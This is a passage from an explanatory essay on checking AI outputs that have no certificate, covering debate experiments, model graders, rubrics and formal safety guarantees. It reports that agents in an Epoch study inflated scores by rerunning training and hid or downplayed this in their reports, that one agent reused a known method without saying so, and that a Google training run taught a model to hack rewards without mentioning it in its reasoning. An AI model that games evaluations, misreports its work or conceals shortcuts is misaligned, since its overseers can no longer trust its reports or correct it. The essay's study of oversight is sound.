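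Their example is a long legal contract, but a contract may not be robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes but does not make the contract robust in their sense. If a contract has 1,000 clauses, changing half the answers about one clause changes only 1 in 2,000 answers. To be sure of catching that, the verifier would need about as many judgements as there are clauses.

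### What judges do in practice

The theorems about debate treat human judgement as the standard of truth. They do not protect against a judge who consistently makes the same mistake, so experiments are needed to find out whether debate helps real judges.

Most early experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Kirchner and colleagues recount that in 2022 Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate for people with limited time. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that people judged better after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. These experiments tested whether debaters can bring out hidden evidence, not whether they can help a judge with an argument that is too hard to follow. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had a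 smaller advantage in later experiments where weak model judges were given problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The 2026 paper itself tests weak judges on answers that can be verified, and its title reports a positive result.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about model judges. Debate helped them little in most settings and sometimes made them less accurate, and adding more judges did not significantly help. People did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when the experimenters combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, though the evidence for this improvement is moderate (p = 0.028). The difference matters because people are slow and expensive, so companies would like models to judge most debates during training.

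Debaters can also win through rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether adding rhetorical strategies to one side of debates with known answers would sway human judges. It used only debates in which the rhetoric had already changed a language model's verdict, so the results cannot show how often rhetoric works in ordinary debates. But training a model to win would reward whichever arguments do work.

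Repeating a human check is also less useful than repeating Freivalds's test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people as verifiers who make mistakes, whereas earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds. Freivalds's rounds are independent because the verifier draws a new random vector each time, but several people may all fall for the same argument. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30 percent chance of accepting a false argument. All five will accept it 0.24 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30 percent of the time if they all fall for the same arguments.

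## What carries over to AI outputs that have no certificate?

People mostly ask AI systems for programs, analyses, plans and advice rather than theorems, often because they could not do the work themselves. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. Its methods include debate and prover–verifier games. A certificate makes such supervision easy, because the person or program that checks it can be far weaker than whatever produced it. Outputs without a certificate can be checked this way only in part.

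| Output | What a check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | whether the proof is valid | whether the formal statement matches the claim |
| Program with tests | whether it passes those tests | how it behaves on other inputs |
| Data analysis with its data and code | whether the code gives the reported numbers | whether the data are sound and the method suits the question |
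| Forecast | what happened, once it has | whether the forecast was reasonable |
| Research plan | whether its facts are right and its budget adds up | whether the plan is any good |
| Judgement that a system is safe | whether the tests it relies on gave the stated results | what the system will do in conditions that nobody tested |

People can check forecasts against what happens, but it takes time to collect enough outcomes to judge a model. Suppose a model gives many events a 70 percent chance and only 60 percent of them happen. Someone would need the outcomes of about 170 of these forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

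Safety is even harder to judge. If a system runs 300 times without an accident, people can be 95 percent confident that its accident rate is below 1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without an accident, all under the conditions the system will meet in use.

Tests of AI systems mostly use outputs that are easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this point about tests of AI research ability and adds two case studies in which agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

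### A research report, claim by claim

Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a better way to train language models. The agent returns a trained model and a report that makes six claims.

| Claim in the report | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The old method scores 60 percent on a standard test. | Look up the source, or run the old method. |
| The new model scores 61.5 percent. | Run the model on the test. |
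| The new method is better than the old one. | Train several models with each method and compare the averages. |
| The gain comes from one particular change. | Undo that change and train again. |
| Nobody has made this change before. | Search the literature, though an empty search proves little. |
| The company should adopt the method. | No test settles this. |

The second claim can be true when the third is false. Suppose the new method does not improve the score, and chance makes scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. An agent that trains ten models and keeps the best will, on average, report a score about 1.5 points above the typical one. Anyone who runs that model on the same test will get the reported score. Readers can confirm the result, but they also need to know how the author selected it, as with the ten bases that 2047 passed.

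The research group Epoch AI found this problem in real reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to develop a new post-training technique, a way to improve a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-made method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of that method's gain, but this fell to 15 percent once Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded gains that broke the task's terms. Fable 5's technique did not help.

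Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the scores. Sol's report did not mention its own reruns. Both reports explained at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms were based on.

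GPT-6 Astra came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and its training data probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but its report did not mention this. It had also searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation.

Owen and Bye write that the first two reports "weren't directly untrue", but the comparison, explanation and claim of novelty in them were misleading. Those parts also take a lot of work to check. Epoch's researchers could see that the reports were misleading because they also had the transcripts. This was one task with a handful of models, so it doesn't show how often AI-written reports mislead. Owen and Bye still conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the reason for delegating it.

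### A penalty for admitting shortcuts

Transcripts help only if models write candidly in them, and training can stop them from doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for reward hacking, or earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model kept taking shortcuts but learned to mention them less often.

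*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of hacks that were silent, meaning the model's reasoning did not mention them, rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 percent.

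If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Admitted hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only admissions would have seen a slight improvement, although total hacks had risen and silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

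When training penalises admissions, a model can avoid the penalty by keeping quiet. Certificates do not have this weakness, because a false certificate fails the check however strongly a company rewards the model for producing them.

### Models that grade proofs in words

When an AI output has no certificate, companies often use a second model to grade it. Proofs in ordinary language are a good way to test this grading, because experts can usually tell whether the grade is right.

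Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader to give a proof 1 point if it is complete and rigorous, half a point if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The grader earned more reward the closer its score came to an expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if it invented the flaw that justified it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real, and included its rating in the grader's reward. The second model's average quality rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

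They then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. Asked to assess its own proofs, this model tended to call them correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The new training therefore rewarded honest self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model can score 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admits the proof is worthless, but it scores zero if it calls the proof perfect. This formula rewards admissions, whereas Google's accidental penalty discouraged them.

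If the grader overlooks a fatal flaw, the formula can give a confident wrong proof the full reward. In the last two rounds of training, no person labelled the new proofs, and a proof counted as correct if repeated grading found no genuine flaw. Shao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, the results agreed well with expert judgement. Experts also graded the final model's best proofs, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence for competition problems, which experts can grade, but weaker evidence for research problems, where fewer people could catch a mistake that the grader keeps making.

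Measurements suggest that graders do much worse on research. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, missed about 40 percent of these errors even when the team combined eight attempts.

They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. When the model read each proof directly, it found 54 percent of the errors in one attempt, and further attempts added almost nothing because it overlooked the same errors each time. If its misses had been independent, two attempts would have found 79 percent.

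Barkallah and colleagues got better results when the model first rewrote the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checked each module separately. In one competition proof, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this result as if it meant that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign, which is false for a set such as {1, −2}. The model detected the error when the two statements were side by side. On the refereed proofs, this method found 66 percent of the errors in one attempt and 71 percent with more attempts.

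Graders also reject good work. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in words. The system let very few wrong or incomplete proofs through, but it marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. Someone who cannot follow the mathematics cannot tell these false alarms from justified rejections.

Another approach is to let the grader either certify an answer or withhold judgement, as the system in *Theoria* (2026) does for difficult questions. It certified 105 of 185 answers, and 9 of those 105 were wrong. Of the 80 it did not certify, 34 were wrong. The error rate was therefore about 9 percent among certified answers, compared with 23 percent overall. This certification is useful, but it is a much weaker guarantee than a SAT proof.

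Partial credit is harder to judge than plain correctness. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked models to grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large disagreements count most. Two human experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Grading without them is closer to research, where nobody has a marking scheme. Some models were also far too generous. Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many on average.

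A model and human experts can mark similar shares of answers correct and still judge the answers differently. In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, a model marked 82 percent of GPT-5's answers to one group of problems correct, and human experts marked 81 percent correct. Yet on one topic, the experts identified made-up claims as the main problem, while the model identified the wrong choice of algorithm. The model seems to have trouble detecting subtly wrong definitions in long proofs. A proof assistant also cannot catch this kind of error in a formal statement.

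The models in these tests are behind today's best, so current error rates may well be lower, but they would have to be much lower before the models could replace certificates. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. A grader that caught two-thirds of the bad papers would still let one through every three days. Kontorovich would prefer ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he could read the formal statements himself.

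This argument is strongest in mathematics, where a single false lemma can invalidate every result that depends on it. A company that wants 100 advertising ideas can tolerate a bad one.

### Rubrics

Many tasks have no right answer for a grader to check against. For these, people write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A model can then score thousands of outputs against the rubric, and developers can use the scores as rewards in training. The three-level scale for DeepSeek's proofs is a simple rubric.

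Rubrics also make it possible to test models on ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

Work with a fatal flaw can still score well on a rubric that adds up points. If a rubric for research reports has ten criteria worth a point each, a report with one invented figure can get 90 percent, even if its whole conclusion depends on that figure. Ospanov and colleagues dealt with this by taking off more points for errors in fundamental steps, since one such error usually undermines several later steps. They could do so because they had a complete solution to compare with. For a research plan, whoever writes the rubric has to guess in advance which flaws would be fatal.

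A rubric also covers only what its writer thought of. This matters more when developers use the rubric for training, because the model then gets better at whatever earns points. If the rubric asks for a section on limitations, the model will learn to write one, whether or not that section names the limitations that matter.

### Lessons from the mathematical cases

The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check than Yang–Mills theory because people had written the formal statement before anyone had a proof. Setting the target first also helps with a research report. If the company in the example had fixed the test, the number of training runs and the comparison beforehand, the agent could not have presented its best run of ten as typical without breaking the terms. But exploratory work often turns up something that nobody thought to ask about, and a target fixed in advance can be the wrong one.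 Epoch fixed its comparison in advance, which made the agents' attempts to inflate their scores easier to detect but did not prevent them.

A checker should be independent of the system whose output it checks. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove claims about whether programs are equivalent, and a separate checker rejected false claims that the models' own judgements had accepted. Its objections also helped models repair 125 of 159 proofs with a rejected step, but only 17 of 46 that had reached the wrong conclusion.

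Independence is a matter of degree, though. The two programs that checked the tetrahedron bound shared a table, and two separately written kernels accepted the false Collatz proof. Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may also miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result that their swarms of research agents produced. A fresh agent isn't influenced by the earlier conversation, but it may make the same mistakes.

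It also helps to disclose which parts of a result nobody has checked. Fukui stated the missing step of the magic-square proof as an explicit condition. Gusev and Bernal Neira released their agents' unedited output and said that they had reviewed only part of it. They found no major scientific error in that part, and estimate that a full review would take months. Such disclosures depend on authors being honest and readers noticing them. The Google run suggests that if institutions punish people or models for admitting what they did not check, they may get fewer admissions without any more checking.

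Readers should not treat a check of one part as a check of the whole. In about one in eight of the OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem. A partial check can still give evidence about the rest if the checker chooses the part at random. Suppose a report makes 200 factual claims and 20 are false. An auditor who checks 20 claims at random will miss every false one only about 11 percent of the time. If the report's author picks the 20 claims, all of them may pass, and the auditor learns nothing about the other 180. Random checks work best when errors are common. If only one claim is false, the auditor will miss it nine times out of ten, even if it is the most important claim in the report.

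### Proofs that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to go further and require certificates for the behaviour of AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be only a limit on the probability of harm.

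Suppose a program controls a water tank 100 centimetres deep. When the water reaches 90 centimetres, the program opens a drain, which takes up to two hours to stop the rise. The world model includes the assumption that the water never rises by more than 4 centimetres an hour, and the specification is that the tank must not overflow. The proof is one line of arithmetic showing that the water gets no higher than 90 + 2 × 4 = 98 centimetres.

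If a storm raises the water by 6 centimetres an hour, the water reaches 102 centimetres and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it applies only if there are no such storms. The specification may also be wrong. It does not mention the street below the drain, so a controller that floods the street still satisfies it. These are the same kinds of mistake as a wrong clause in the colouring puzzle, but here people have to translate the physical world instead of a puzzle.

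No one can prove that a world model is right, since a proof can only connect one formal statement to another. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this rules out strong guarantees about what AI systems will do in the physical world. The difficulty grows as tasks become more complex. Engineers know a lot about how fast tanks fill, but nobody has a mathematical model of what a million readers will do with a chatbot's advice, or a formal definition of what would harm them.

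Supporters of the framework have several replies, one of which is to make the world model cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to allow for uncertainty, including kinds that nobody can assign a probability to. If the model allows a rise of 7 centimetres an hour, the program has to open the drain by the time the water reaches 85 centimetres, and the proof gives a maximum level of 99. The tank then holds less water, and if the model were too cautious, no useful program would pass.

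Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. If a gauge shows the water rising faster than 4 centimetres an hour, the system could switch control to a simpler backup. This works if the backup acts in time, which is plausible for a tank but less so for an AI system whose mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

A third reply is that every judgement of safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a proof forces people to write them down. Someone who tests the tank for a year also assumes that future storms will resemble past ones, perhaps without noticing. When the assumptions are written down, a hydrologist who knows nothing about software can object to the figure of 4 centimetres. This is an advantage only if the world model is short enough for people to read. A model of a whole economy might run to millions of lines, and its users would face the same problem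 as a reader of the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of the finite simple groups, but without a known theorem to test the model against.

As with a wrong encoding, a better proof does not reduce the risk that the world model or the specification is wrong. That risk might be small for the tank after decades of rainfall records, but nobody knows how to estimate it for a highly capable AI system acting in the open world.
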